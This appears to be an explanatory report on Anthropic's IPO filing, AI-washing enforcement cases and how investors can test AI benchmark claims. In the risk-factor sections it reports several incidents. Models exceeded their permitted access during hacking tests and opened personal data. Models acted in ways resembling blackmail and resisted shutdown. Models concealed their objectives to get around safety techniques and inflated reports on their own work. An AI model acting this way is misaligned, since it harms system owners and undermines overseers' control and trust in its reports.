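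Like the growth in revenue, these figures are good evidence that Claude is useful, but they measure how much customers use Claude, not how often it succeeds. In *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1* (2026), the investor Paul Kedrosky points out that about 80 percent of revenue in the first half of the year came from customers who pay by usage. If each attempt at a job costs the customer $2, Anthropic earns $2 when Claude succeeds the first time and $6 when it needs three attempts. Some of the revenue therefore comes from failed attempts, at least until the customer finds a better model.

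Customers' spending on Claude also doesn't include what they pay people to check its work. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, argues that companies can oversell AI's productivity benefits by ignoring this cost. If Claude drafts a contract for $5 and a lawyer spends an hour correcting it, Anthropic's accounts show only the $5.

Sales figures also go out of date quickly. According to Kedrosky, more than 80 percent of third-quarter revenue came from models Anthropic had released in the previous six months. If that pattern continues, most of the company's revenue in late 2027 will come from models no customer has tried yet.

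### The plan to have AI build AI

Mowshowitz reads "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, as Anthropic's core business plan. He says Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. Anyone who buys the shares is therefore betting heavily on a capability the company does not yet fully have.

Anthropic wrote that its models produce "a large and growing share of our code" and increasingly do its research, including safety research, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

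In the first version of the filing, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its own progress "until after it has occurred" (Carpenter (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO statement*). The company was much more definite a week later in Amendment No. 1, where, according to Rijo, it wrote that it "may imminently meet" its definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". It cited internal estimates and its expectations for future models. The definition comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety rules it wrote for itself, and meeting it would trigger extra precautions.

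Anthropic put this sentence among the risk factors 16 days before it priced the shares, but an enthusiastic investor would read it as excellent news. If Anthropic used any warning in the prospectus as an advertisement, it was most likely this one.

There is also an innocent explanation. If a company's own estimates show that an acceleration is close, it would mislead investors by telling them only that it might fail to notice one. METR found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed an early-warning threshold for automated research, so "imminently" may have been too cautious.

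The sentence is also easier to test than a similar one in an essay, because if investors sued and the case reached discovery, Anthropic would have to produce the estimates it cited. Investors can't currently see those estimates.

Anthropic also described a risk of using AI to build AI. In a passage from the risk factors that Carpenter quotes, the company warned that a flaw in today's models could pass into the next ones, "compounding across successive versions". For example, if Claude writes the tests for its successor and overlooks a certain kind of mistake, the successor can pass with that mistake and then write the tests for the model after it. Exaggeration could spread in the same way if models write inflated reports on their successors, as they did on their own work in Epoch AI's test.

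### The warnings

The risk factors in Anthropic's prospectus run to about 69,800 words. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, compares this with 50,400 words for Quantinuum, which builds quantum computers, and 15,600 for Meta. Hardly anyone thinks Quantinuum endangers humanity, so length alone is weak evidence of danger. Jay Ritter, who studies IPOs at the University of Florida, noted that companies commonly list a wide range of risks before going public, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

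In an unusual disclosure, Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misuse it, turn it into a weapon or let it operate with a high degree of autonomy. It acknowledged that people inside the company share this concern. Although it advertises its care, Anthropic also wrote that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, Nolan reported. It said its ability to measure how well the models are aligned, meaning how well they pursue the goals their developers intended, "may decline as a result".

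Anthropic also wrote that a catastrophe might exceed the capacity of any single insurer, and perhaps of the whole insurance industry. Shareholders would be unlikely to read this warning as a hidden boast.

#### Incidents that had already happened

Four of Anthropic's models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during hacking tests, according to Mills. In one case, a model found a password, used it to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed system settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond the tasks it gave them or tried to evade oversight.

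The company also disclosed that AI models, including its own, had behaved in ways resembling blackmail and had tried to resist being shut down. It presented these as things that had already happened rather than as future possibilities, as a careful lawyer would recommend given the lawsuits against Alphabet and Facebook.

These disclosures are the strongest evidence in the filing that Anthropic's safety claims have some basis. An investor with a record of the test could check whether a model really used that password, but no investor can disprove the claim that AI might someday threaten humanity. A critic might say that the break-in also advertises Claude's hacking skills, and it does, but few companies would choose to promote a product by disclosing that it opened a stranger's private data during their own testing.

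#### Safety as a reason to buy

Ortutay writes that AI's enormous risk and potential are together, in some ways, Anthropic's main selling point, since the company courts business customers by emphasizing how careful it is. A bank that worries about AI agents deleting its records might pay more for a developer it trusts. This pitch works best if AI is dangerous but Claude is less dangerous than competing models.

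Anthropic can make this pitch without exaggerating what Claude can do, but it could profit from exaggerating how well it controls Claude. The four break-ins make that control look worse. Anthropic also warned that a serious accident with any developer's AI could damage the whole industry's reputation, so it can't count on gaining customers from a rival's accident.

### Did Anthropic play the danger down?

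Mills called these the wildest IPO risk factors in history, and the filing is extreme next to other companies' prospectuses. Mowshowitz instead compared it with what Anthropic's leaders say elsewhere and with how dangerous he thinks AI is, and concluded that Anthropic was "downplaying the danger quite a lot". He objected that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and that it mostly treated aligning AI as an ordinary technical difficulty. He thought the company wanted to sound as normal as possible while still claiming a grand mission.

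The wording quoted from the filing bears him out on most points.

| Subject | What Anthropic or Amodei said elsewhere | What Anthropic wrote in the filing |
|---|---|---|
| Code written by AI | More than 80 percent of recently merged code | "A large and growing share" |
| Agents out of control | A swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months | Systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale" |
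| Human extinction | A 10 to 25 percent chance that AI destroys humanity | AI could pose "existential risks" |
| Faster AI research | Progress has drastically sped up since about the summer | Anthropic "may imminently meet" its definition of dramatic acceleration |
| Slowing down | Developers should coordinate | The same, as Mowshowitz reads it |

In the first three rows, a general statement replaces a number or a date. "Could" covers both a one-in-a-million chance and Amodei's one in four. If an investor accepted even his lower figure of 10 percent, the expected loss would be about $150 billion of Anthropic's $1.5 trillion value. That is plainly material, but Anthropic probably had no duty to repeat the estimate because Amodei has given it in public.

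Anthropic and its bankers toned down the danger in the prospectus, which is a problem for the theory that warning of danger helps sell shares. A prospectus is the main document a company uses to sell its shares, so if they thought fear raised the price, they should have made the danger more vivid there.

The rival explanation is that Amodei and the lawyers were writing for different readers. Amodei wants to persuade legislators and the public, who remember a specific threat such as a botnet better than a general remark about autonomy. Securities lawyers write for a judge who may read the filing years later, after the shares have fallen. They include every risk they can think of but leave out dates and percentages, because forecasts in an IPO lack the legal protection given to forecasts by listed companies. This would produce a very long list of mildly worded warnings, which is roughly what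 Anthropic published.

Anthropic's lawyers evidently saw Amodei's frankness as a legal problem. According to Chakravorti, the company warned investors that its own public statements about AI's risks "may be used against us in litigation". Nolan reports that it also listed Amodei's reputation as a risk. Anthropic had ways to get publicity without accepting legal exposure. Garfinkle noted that it spent over $3 billion on marketing in the first half of 2026.

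Supporters of the theory can reply that Amodei had already done the advertising in his essays by October, so the prospectus didn't need to be dramatic. That is possible, since investors could read both. But it makes the theory much harder to test, because a dramatic prospectus and a restrained one would both count in its favor. Records of what executives told fund managers on the roadshow would be better evidence, but the company has no duty to publish them.

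The mild wording counts against the idea that Anthropic sold its shares by frightening people, but it doesn't show what Amodei believes.

Anthropic's warnings can make Claude look powerful only if investors believe them, and some readers were dismissive. When the software developer Manton Reece read in September that Anthropic would warn investors about existential risk, he responded "Yawn" and put the risk to humanity at zero (Reece (2026)).

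### What critics thought was missing

#### Promises that bind the company

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. On the cover of the filing, Anthropic gives that purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

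This duty is hard to enforce. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue directors for failing to balance these interests. In a listed company, those suing must together own at least 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Someone harmed by Claude who owns no shares cannot sue on this ground. Courts also usually accept decisions that directors made with good information and no conflict of interest.

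Anthropic also did not promise to slow down alone. Mowshowitz reads the filing as committing the company to admit outside evaluators, while the rest of Amodei's plan has to wait for the rest of the industry. Amodei's essay also called for coordination, so the filing is consistent with what Anthropic told the public.

Anthropic could, however, have made its safety promises more credible by writing a pledge into the prospectus. Investors could sue if the company never meant to keep it, so making the pledge there would have been riskier for an insincere company than for a sincere one. Anthropic's lawyers would have had good reason to object, since circumstances change and competitors might not follow. Still, without such a pledge, its safety promises are less credible than its account of the four break-ins.

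#### Founder control

The seven founders share control of a special share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body whose trustees are supposed to have no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of the directors. Public shareholders therefore can't choose the board even if they all vote together. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed the day before the shares were priced, described the same arrangement.

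Kedrosky summarized the offer as capital without control, and warned that such arrangements seem fine until unhappy shareholders want change. If executives exaggerated what Claude can do, shareholders who lost money could sell their shares or sue, but they couldn't vote the executives out.

Defenders of founder control usually argue that it lets the founders resist shareholders who want faster releases and fewer tests. Mills describes that pressure as a real threat to Anthropic's safety commitments, and Anthropic acknowledged that its models' abilities might advance faster than its safety measures. But the argument holds only if the founders remain more cautious than their investors, and the trust is only a partial check on them. Mowshowitz considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and says the founders and employees can overrule it if they act together.

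#### Harm to everyone else

Chakravorti's main complaint is that Anthropic described how AI could harm its shareholders but not how it could harm other people. He compared the filing with a register of 103 AI risks that he and the charity Oxfam compiled. The register includes people in the Netherlands whom a fraud-detection algorithm wrongly flagged, and a Kenyan worker whose job labeling toxic content was traumatic. By his reading, Anthropic mentioned people's overreliance on AI once and never mentioned that they might lose skills by depending on it. He wants the company to publish a separate "Public Risk Statement".

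Securities law requires a prospectus to disclose risks to the investment, so it is an unlikely place to find harm to Dutch families, particularly harm caused by another organization's software. Anthropic did discuss some public dangers outside the risk factors section. Carpenter quotes passages about AI concentrating power and wealth and about misaligned systems causing large-scale harm that their operators can't see or understand. Still, Anthropic chose a legal form that requires it to consider the public, and Delaware law already requires it to report periodically on how it has done so. Chakravorti's proposal would fit better in that report. It could also help investors judge capability, because he wants the company to say who checks the AI's work and whether they have time to do it properly.

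#### The third quarter

Amendment No. 1 disclosed Anthropic's third-quarter results, so the charge that the company was hiding them no longer held. The results looked worse than the figures already in the press. Bloomberg had reported an adjusted operating margin of 11 percent, which leaves out some costs. Rijo reports that with those costs included, Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third.

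Anthropic's IPO prospectus disclosed both its second-quarter profit and the loss that followed. Gruber had predicted in September that the company would feed stories about its profitability to the press but never claim it in writing.

### Other AI companies' prospectuses

SpaceX is a useful comparison because it merged in February with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and Musk has warned about AI for longer than almost any other executive. If such warnings reliably raised share prices, he was well placed to benefit from them. Yet SpaceX's risk factors were less than half as long as Anthropic's, and Mills considers Anthropic the first company in modern history to describe such extreme existential risks in an IPO filing. Investors still bought SpaceX's shares, though they were also paying for its rocket and satellite businesses.

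The Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax went public in Hong Kong in January 2026, raising around $600 million each. Zhipu's prospectus described it as China's largest independent developer of large language models, based on a ranking by 2024 revenue in a report that Zhipu paid the consultancy Frost & Sullivan to write. Companies listing in Hong Kong often support their claims with such reports. An investor can check a revenue ranking more easily than a claim about an "age of miracles", but the ranking doesn't measure how well Zhipu's models work.

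MiniMax emphasized its reach, reporting more than 200 million users of its products. Its shares doubled on their first day, so an AI company can excite investors without warning them that AI could cause a catastrophe. These offerings were much smaller than Anthropic's, and Hong Kong investors may have bought for different reasons, including the shortage of listed Chinese AI developers.

OpenAI has not published a prospectus, and Gary Marcus has suggested that it is delaying because it does not want outsiders to see its figures. Anthropic's experience shows why a company might want to delay, since within a week of publishing its S-1 it had to report slower growth and an operating loss. But delay would not hide OpenAI's figures for long, because a prospectus in the second half of 2027 would have to include audited accounts for 2026. Waiting helps only if OpenAI expects its results to improve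 enough by then that the 2026 figures look less important. Marcus's suggestion will be more plausible if those accounts show a weak second half of 2026, and will have little support if the results are strong.

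## What has happened to companies that made false AI claims?

Most of the companies that US agencies have pursued over false AI claims were small and had told simple lies, such as saying that software did work that people were doing. No agency is known to have charged a frontier developer over a benchmark score or a forecast of what its models will do. The closest any has come is an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law.

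### Selling AI that didn't exist

The SEC brought its first two AI-washing cases in March 2024, both against investment firms. Delphia, a Toronto firm, claimed from 2019 to 2023 that its AI used client data to get better at predicting "which companies and trends are about to make it big", but the SEC (2024) found that it had no such AI. Global Predictions, in San Francisco, falsely called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor".

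Delphia was easy to catch because the SEC inspects investment advisers. The firm told inspectors in 2021 that it had not built the algorithm, but kept advertising it for two more years. The SEC does not inspect AI developers this way.

In June 2024 the SEC and the Justice Department both charged Ilit Raz, the founder of Joonko, a recruitment start-up that had since closed. Rhinesmith, Marcus and colleagues describe the case in *AI Washing Enforcement Continues, Highlighting Risks to Companies and Investors*. Joonko had never sold shares to the public, but securities law also protects private investors. OpenAI can therefore be liable today for what it tells its private investors, even though it has not published a prospectus.

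### People doing the software's work

Presto Automation sold Presto Voice, a system that takes orders at drive-through restaurants. The SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025) shows in unusual detail how a company can exaggerate an AI performance figure.

In five registration statements between October 2022 and May 2023, Presto claimed that the product eliminated human order taking. The first version of its own software only turned spoken orders into text, and workers in the Philippines, India and elsewhere entered every order. A more advanced version, which Presto began testing in June 2023, still needed a person to enter about 70 percent of orders. At its largest customer's restaurants, Presto used another company's software, which it had described to investors as its own.

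Presto also told investors that its "non-intervention" rate was above 95 percent. An analyst who covered the stock took this to mean that no human had stepped in on those orders, but Presto counted only interventions by restaurant staff. If staff stepped in on 5 of 100 orders, Presto could report 95 percent even if workers abroad had entered all 100.

Executives knew this was misleading. One warned in January 2023 that the company was advertising its accuracy to investors while "AI is doing NONE of the work". Presto corrected its statements only after it learned that the SEC was investigating. By then, in late 2023, its average rate was 85 percent even by its own definition.

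A frontier developer could mislead investors in the same way with a true number. A claim that a model completed 95 percent of its tasks "autonomously" would mean much less if engineers had restarted failed attempts or corrected the model's plans. Skeptics raised this problem when they asked what role humans had played in Claude Mythos Preview's discoveries.

Nate sold an app that supposedly used AI to complete purchases on any shopping website. Prosecutors allege in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York) that the true automation rate was "effectively zero" and that hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call center placed the orders. The founder, Albert Saniger, allegedly restricted access to the dashboard that displayed the rate and told employees it was a trade secret. He raised more than $42 million,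 according to the SEC's *Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger* (2025).

Investors who tried the app could easily have been impressed. Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* (2026), a law firm's review of these cases, notes that Saniger allegedly gave investors' orders priority so that they would go smoothly. A news article questioned Nate's use of AI in June 2022, but Saniger allegedly kept telling people that humans handled only a few kinds of task.

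Nate's former CEO pleaded not guilty to US fraud charges in December 2025, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025). Quinn Emanuel called this the first case about AI disclosure to head for trial. Companies such as Presto had settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings, so judges have had few chances to decide how far the law on AI washing reaches.

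### Invented results and baseless forecasts

Kubient's case comes closest to a company publishing a false test score in its prospectus. The company sold AI software meant to detect when programs, rather than people, were viewing online advertisements. It claimed in its IPO documents that the software had prevented about 300 percent more fraud than competing products. According to Quinn Emanuel, the SEC alleged that the company had analyzed no actual data. The former chief executive pleaded guilty in a parallel criminal case over the company's accounts.

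In the largest case, the alleged lies were mostly about revenue rather than AI. iLearningEngines, which sold AI training software to businesses, listed on the Nasdaq in April 2024 and reported $421 million in revenue for 2023. Prosecutors allege that at least 90 percent of it was fake. According to Debevoise's *DOJ Signals AI Prosecution Priorities with Charges Against AI Technology Company Executives* (2026), the company allegedly sent investors' and lenders' money to sham customers, which sent it back as payment for software. After an investment research firm published its suspicions in August 2024, the shares fell by more than half, and the company filed for bankruptcy that December.

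An August 2026 case shows that the SEC is willing to challenge a forecast. GenesisAI, a start-up that planned a marketplace for AI products, told investors that its revenue could reach $250 million by 2024 and raised $5.3 million from more than 4,000 people. The SEC's *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili* (2026) alleges that the projections had no reasonable basis because the marketplace was in testing until 2022 and never became commercially viable. The SEC accused the founder only of negligence.

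GenesisAI had forecast its revenue, so the SEC could compare the forecast with the state of the business. OpenAI's forecast that recursive self-improvement will arrive by March 2028 is harder to check, because nobody can reliably estimate such a date. The SEC would have more evidence if OpenAI's researchers had told managers that the date was unrealistic.

### Claims the seller had not tested

The FTC's long-standing policy requires a company to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim about a product before making it. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. This requirement is close to a test of whether a capability is overstated.

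In September 2024 the FTC announced five cases under the name Operation AI Comply. Claims Journal's *FTC Announces Crackdown on Deceptive AI Claims, Schemes* (2024) reported that three were against businesses that promised customers passive income from online stores. A fourth was against DoNotPay, which called its chatbot "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that DoNotPay had never tested the chatbot against human lawyers, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr's *The FTC Announces New Enforcement Actions Against Certain Businesses*. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2024) thought that four of the five cases would be unremarkable without the connection to AI.

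Two months later, the FTC acted against Evolv Technologies, a listed company that sold AI weapons scanners to schools. It alleged that Evolv had exaggerated how well the scanners distinguished weapons from harmless objects. One scanner had missed a seven-inch knife that a student then used in a stabbing. Because schools bought the scanners for protection, exaggerating their accuracy also meant overstating how safe people were.

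The FTC's case against Workado, which sold software for detecting AI-written text, centered on the company's advertised accuracy of 98 percent. According to the FTC, independent testing found that the detector was 53 percent accurate on general-purpose text. Random guessing would be right about 50 percent of the time. The FTC alleged that the model had been trained or adjusted only for academic writing, although Workado said it had also used blog posts and Wikipedia entries.

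A detector could score 98 percent in a fair test on academic essays and still be nearly useless on blog posts. AI developers can make the same mistake if they test a model on neat programming exercises and then advertise the score to companies with large, messy programs.

Under the final order, Workado may not advertise its detectors' accuracy without "competent and reliable evidence". Crowell's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) says that the standards for such evidence are still developing, but that companies will probably need information about how they trained and tested their models.

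| Company | Year of the outcome or latest known step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Delphia | 2024 | $225,000 penalty |
| Global Predictions | 2024 | $175,000 penalty |
| DoNotPay | 2024 | $193,000 payment |
| Evolv | 2024 | No fine, but some schools could cancel their contracts |
| Presto | 2025 | No fine, after the SEC considered its finances |
| Kubient | 2025 | Former chief executive sentenced to a year and a day in prison |
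| Workado | 2025 | No fine, but accuracy claims need reliable evidence |
| Nate | 2025 | Founder pleaded not guilty |
| iLearningEngines | 2026 | Two former executives charged |
| GenesisAI | 2026 | Founder agreed to pay about $109,000 |
| Air AI | 2026 | $50,000 payment out of an $18 million judgment |

The FTC alleged that Air AI misled small businesses about how much its product would help them grow. According to CFO Dive, the agency suspended most of the judgment because the company and its operators couldn't pay.

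These sums are unlikely to deter a well-funded company. GenesisAI's founder agreed to pay about 2 percent of what the company had raised. The FTC also has limited power to collect money for a first offense, partly because of the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*. A criminal charge is a much stronger deterrent, since Saniger faces up to 20 years in prison on each of two counts.

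### The investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic

On September 30, 2026, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over dangers to consumers, according to the Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). The agency had opened the investigation that summer, before most of the executives' September statements about a slowdown.

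On October 14 the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which work much like subpoenas. An FTC spokesperson told CBS News that the agency was gathering information about potential consumer protection violations (CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026)). The more specific details come from a single unnamed source, who told Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, that each demand was more than 50 pages long and covered security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. The source also said the FTC planned to make top executives testify.

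The FTC has not said whether it is treating the companies' safety statements as advertising claims. Its reported interest in both marketing and safeguards would fit that approach, because the FTC could compare what a company told customers with what its engineers knew. Brinsa (2026) suggests in *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* that words such as "sandboxed" (sealed off from other systems) could become testable product claims. If a company told a bank that its agents ran in a sealed environment, but the company's records showed that they could reach the internet, the FTC might have a case.

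But the agency has asked for this kind of material before. In 2023 it demanded that OpenAI hand over its public statements about its products' capabilities, accuracy and risks, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. No public charges followed in the next two years.

Curi reported that on October 14 a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about how safe its chatbot was. The attorneys general are treating safety statements as claims about a product. If they win, other AI companies will have to be more careful when they call a model safe.

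The attorneys general accuse OpenAI of making its product sound too safe. Consumer protection law is less suited to Burry's complaint that AI companies make their products sound too dangerous, since few people buy a chatbot because it might take over the internet. But a security company might pay extra for a model whose developer had exaggerated its hacking skills, which would be closer to ordinary false advertising.

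An executive's essay about public policy would also have strong protection as free speech. Commercial speech has less protection, and California's highest court decided in 2002 that Nike's press releases and letters defending conditions in its suppliers' factories could count as commercial speech. The activist Marc Kasky had sued Nike over those statements in 1998. The US Supreme Court took the case but dismissed it in 2003 without settling the question, and Nike then paid $1.5 million to end the lawsuit. A state could use the California court's reasoning against a company's false warning about its own model, especially one in a letter to customers. The same reasoning would be much less likely to succeed against Amodei's essay asking governments and rival developers to coordinate.

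### Investors' own lawsuits

Private lawsuits over AI have become more common. Cornerstone Research, a consulting firm that tracks securities class actions with Stanford Law School, counted 7 related to AI in 2023, 15 in 2024 and 12 in the first half of 2025. They were about 7 percent of all securities class actions in 2024 and about 11 percent in the first half of 2025. The counts depend on which suits are classed as AI cases, since a suit about fake revenue at an AI company has little to do with exaggerated claims about technology.

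Several of these suits depended on whether the company had said anything that evidence could disprove. In 2023 a federal judge in Ohio let investors pursue part of their case against Upstart, which uses an AI model to assess borrowers. The judge dismissed some of the company's praise for its model as puffery, but allowed claims over statements such as that the model outperformed traditional credit scores and adapted quickly to changes in the economy. Loan repayment records can show whether such statements were true.

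GigaCloud, an online marketplace for furniture and other bulky goods, told IPO investors that it used AI in its logistics. Whether a company uses AI is a factual question, even when people disagree about how good the AI is. A short seller, an investor who profits when a share price falls, reported finding no sign that GigaCloud used it. In January 2025 a federal judge in New York let investors sue over the IPO documents but dismissed their fraud claims because they had not shown guilty intent.

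In June 2024 Apple presented a more personal version of its assistant, Siri, but in March 2025 it postponed the main features. Shareholders sued in June 2025, alleging that Apple had no working prototype when it made the announcement. A claim such as "Siri will be more helpful than ever" would probably be puffery, and a release date is a forecast, but a demonstration can imply that the feature already works. The shareholders' case was therefore strongest where it concerned what Apple had built by June 2024.

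Tesla won a similar dispute over forecasts. In September 2024, a federal judge in California dismissed a shareholder suit over the company's and Elon Musk's statements about self-driving software. The judge held that the law protected some of the statements because they were about future plans, and that shareholders hadn't adequately shown that Tesla or Musk knew the others were false. But in December 2025, California's motor vehicle regulator adopted another judge's finding that Tesla had misled customers with the name "Autopilot". The regulator didn't have to show that investors had lost money or that executives had intended to deceive anyone.

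The iLearningEngines case shows how much access to evidence can matter. In March 2026 a judge dismissed the investors' class action without letting them try again, ruling that they had not adequately alleged false statements or guilty intent, among other failings. Miller & Chevalier (2026), the law firm that represented the former chief executive, announced the dismissal on March 27. Three weeks later, prosecutors made public their charges against him. A grand jury can obtain bank records and question witnesses in secret, while investors usually have to write their complaint without seeing the company's internal documents.

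Anthropic's shares closed on December 4 above the $83 offering price, which caps Section 11 damages, so IPO buyers had little to sue over. If the shares fall well below $83, lawyers will have a strong incentive to check every number in the filing against Anthropic's records.

### Why agencies haven't challenged a frontier benchmark score

Small companies account for most of the AI cases, but US agencies have pursued larger technology companies for other false claims. The SEC charged Theranos, a blood-testing company that had raised more than $700 million, and Nikola, a truck maker that paid a $125 million penalty. Nikola had released a video of a prototype truck that seemed to be driving but was rolling downhill. Size alone therefore doesn't explain why no frontier developer has faced a similar case.

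Frontier developers' claims are harder to disprove than Presto's claim, which was false because people were entering the orders. A frontier developer may have several truthful scores for the same model and publicize the best one. In April 2025 Meta advertised a high ranking for its Llama 4 Maverick model on LMArena, a website where users compare chatbots' answers. Meta had entered an experimental version optimized for conversation, and the public version ranked much lower. Critics called this misleading, but Meta had labeled the tested version as experimental. An investor who sued would have had to show that the label was inadequate and that the ranking affected the share price.

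Proving what executives knew would also be difficult. Prosecutors allege that Saniger had one dashboard showing an automation rate near zero, whereas a frontier developer has thousands of mixed test results and researchers who honestly disagree about what they mean. An executive might also in good faith repeat a model's inflated report of its own results. That would not be fraud, although carelessness may be enough for an FTC case or some SEC charges.

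A failed start-up is also an easier target for regulators, because once its money is gone, investors look for someone to blame and former employees have less reason to stay silent. Anthropic is still growing quickly, and customers who dislike Claude can switch to another model instead of complaining to a regulator.

Agencies tend to bring cases they can prove, so their record shows which exaggerations are easiest to prove. That record is weak evidence that frontier developers are honest, and it doesn't show that they are dishonest. The strongest case against a frontier developer would probably look like the one against Presto. The developer's internal tests would contradict a score it had given investors, and messages would show that executives knew.

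### Could enforcement silence honest companies?

Companies may respond to lawsuits by making vaguer claims. If a developer could be sued for saying that its model scored 90 percent but not for calling it "our most capable model", a cautious lawyer will recommend the second statement. Investors would then see fewer false scores, but they would also lose accurate ones. An order like Workado's reduces this problem because it lets the company publish any score it can support. Developers with good evidence would still want to publish their scores, since customers compare models before buying.

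Honest forecasts are more vulnerable to lawsuits. Suppose a developer's researchers put the chance of automating their own work by 2028 at 60 percent. Publishing the estimate would help governments prepare, but the company could expect lawsuits if it turned out to be wrong. Congress gave listed companies special protection for forecasts partly for this reason. The SEC alleged only negligence in the GenesisAI case, which might worry an honest forecaster, but the company allegedly also cited a customer waiting list that did not exist, which is much worse than making a wrong forecast. A developer that published its reasons and its uncertainty would be in a much better position.

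The current FTC seems to share some of the concern about overreach. Rytr, one of the five original targets of Operation AI Comply, sold a writing tool that could produce fake product reviews. In December 2025 the FTC withdrew its order against the company, saying the order unduly burdened AI innovation. But that order punished Rytr for what customers might do with the tool, and the agency has continued to pursue companies that lie about their own products.

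The worry is most serious for safety incidents. According to Brinsa, OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to search its own records, and it found that its models had broken into other organizations' systems. The FTC can use those findings against Anthropic. The agency also plans to request information from METR, which investigated the Hugging Face attack. Developers may search less carefully if they expect penalties for what they find, and may give evaluators less access if they expect the evaluators' files to reach a regulator. Investors and the public would then hear fewer accurate warnings.

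Aviation regulators deal with a similar problem by giving people a reason to report. Since the 1970s, US pilots who promptly report an unintentional safety violation to a system run by NASA have usually been able to avoid a penalty. The protection does not cover crimes. A similar rule for AI developers could protect a company that quickly reports a break-in by its model, but leave it liable if it tells customers the break-in never happened.

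## How can investors test claims about AI performance?

Lawsuits and enforcement mostly help after investors have lost money. To check a claim before buying, an investor has to rely on public test results, customers' experience and the company's accounts.

Suppose a developer tells investors that its model "does the work of a skilled engineer" and cites a score of 90 percent on a public benchmark of 500 programming tasks. The score may exaggerate what the model can do. Even if it doesn't, the model may do worse on customers' tasks than on the benchmark, or customers may pay too little to cover the cost of the work.

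### From the score to the model's ability

A score on 500 tasks is only an estimate of how the model would do on similar tasks. Its standard error, the typical size of the chance variation, is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 500) ≈ 0.013,

or about 1.3 percentage points. The true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 87 to 93 percent. If a rival scores 92 percent, the standard error of the difference is about 1.8 points, so the rival's lead could easily be luck. Analysts can compare the models more precisely if both companies publish their results task by task.

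The formula also assumes that the tasks resemble the work the investor cares about. SWE-bench Verified, for years the best-known programming benchmark, has 500 problems from 12 open-source projects, and almost half come from one of them, the web framework Django. A bank with 40-year-old payment software would learn little from the score.

#### Leaked questions and faulty grading

Public benchmarks become less reliable over time because their questions and answers end up in the text that developers use to train new models. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, which it had helped create in 2024, after finding that leading models had been trained on some of the problems and could reproduce parts of the official solutions.

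OpenAI also audited 138 problems that models often failed. In at least 59 percent of them (about 82), the automatic grading rejected some correct solutions. An engineer who solved all 500 problems correctly might therefore score as low as 84 percent. A model that scores 95 percent may be very good, or it may have memorized the particular solutions the grading accepts.

An investor can ask how the model does on problems written after its training ended. If it scores 90 percent on old problems and 65 percent on equally hard new ones, the higher score probably reflects memorization as well as skill.

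#### The test setup

Developers also choose the test setup, meaning the tools, instructions and number of attempts they give the model. A clear recent example is ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal by experimenting.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported in July that GPT-5.6 Sol scored about three times as high with two settings changed. One let the model keep its earlier reasoning, which it otherwise lost after every move, and the other let it condense its history when it grew too long. On one game, no leading model had got past the first level under the official setup, but Sol solved all six levels with the new settings.

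The gap remained with OpenAI's next models. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the test, reported GPT-6 Astra's score under its standard setup in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. This setup lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) compared this score with the one under OpenAI's setup. In November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent, but only with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, as *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) also noted. Zvi Mowshowitz quoted ARC Prize's figure for the standard setup.

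| Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted for OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Both columns are accurate. A customer who uses OpenAI's own tools will normally get the features that raised the score, so the higher score may better predict that customer's experience. An investor comparing developers needs the score from the standard setup. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent under that setup, so each company could truthfully present its own model as the leader.

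ARC Prize also published the cost of the GPT-6 Astra test, about $26,000. A claim that a model can replace an engineer means little without a price, since a model that needs $500 of computing for an hour's work would cost more than most engineers. At $26,000, a large fund could afford to repeat such a test itself. Constantin reported that ARC Prize revised five of its metrics after the launch, so the fund should keep a dated copy of anything it compares its results with.

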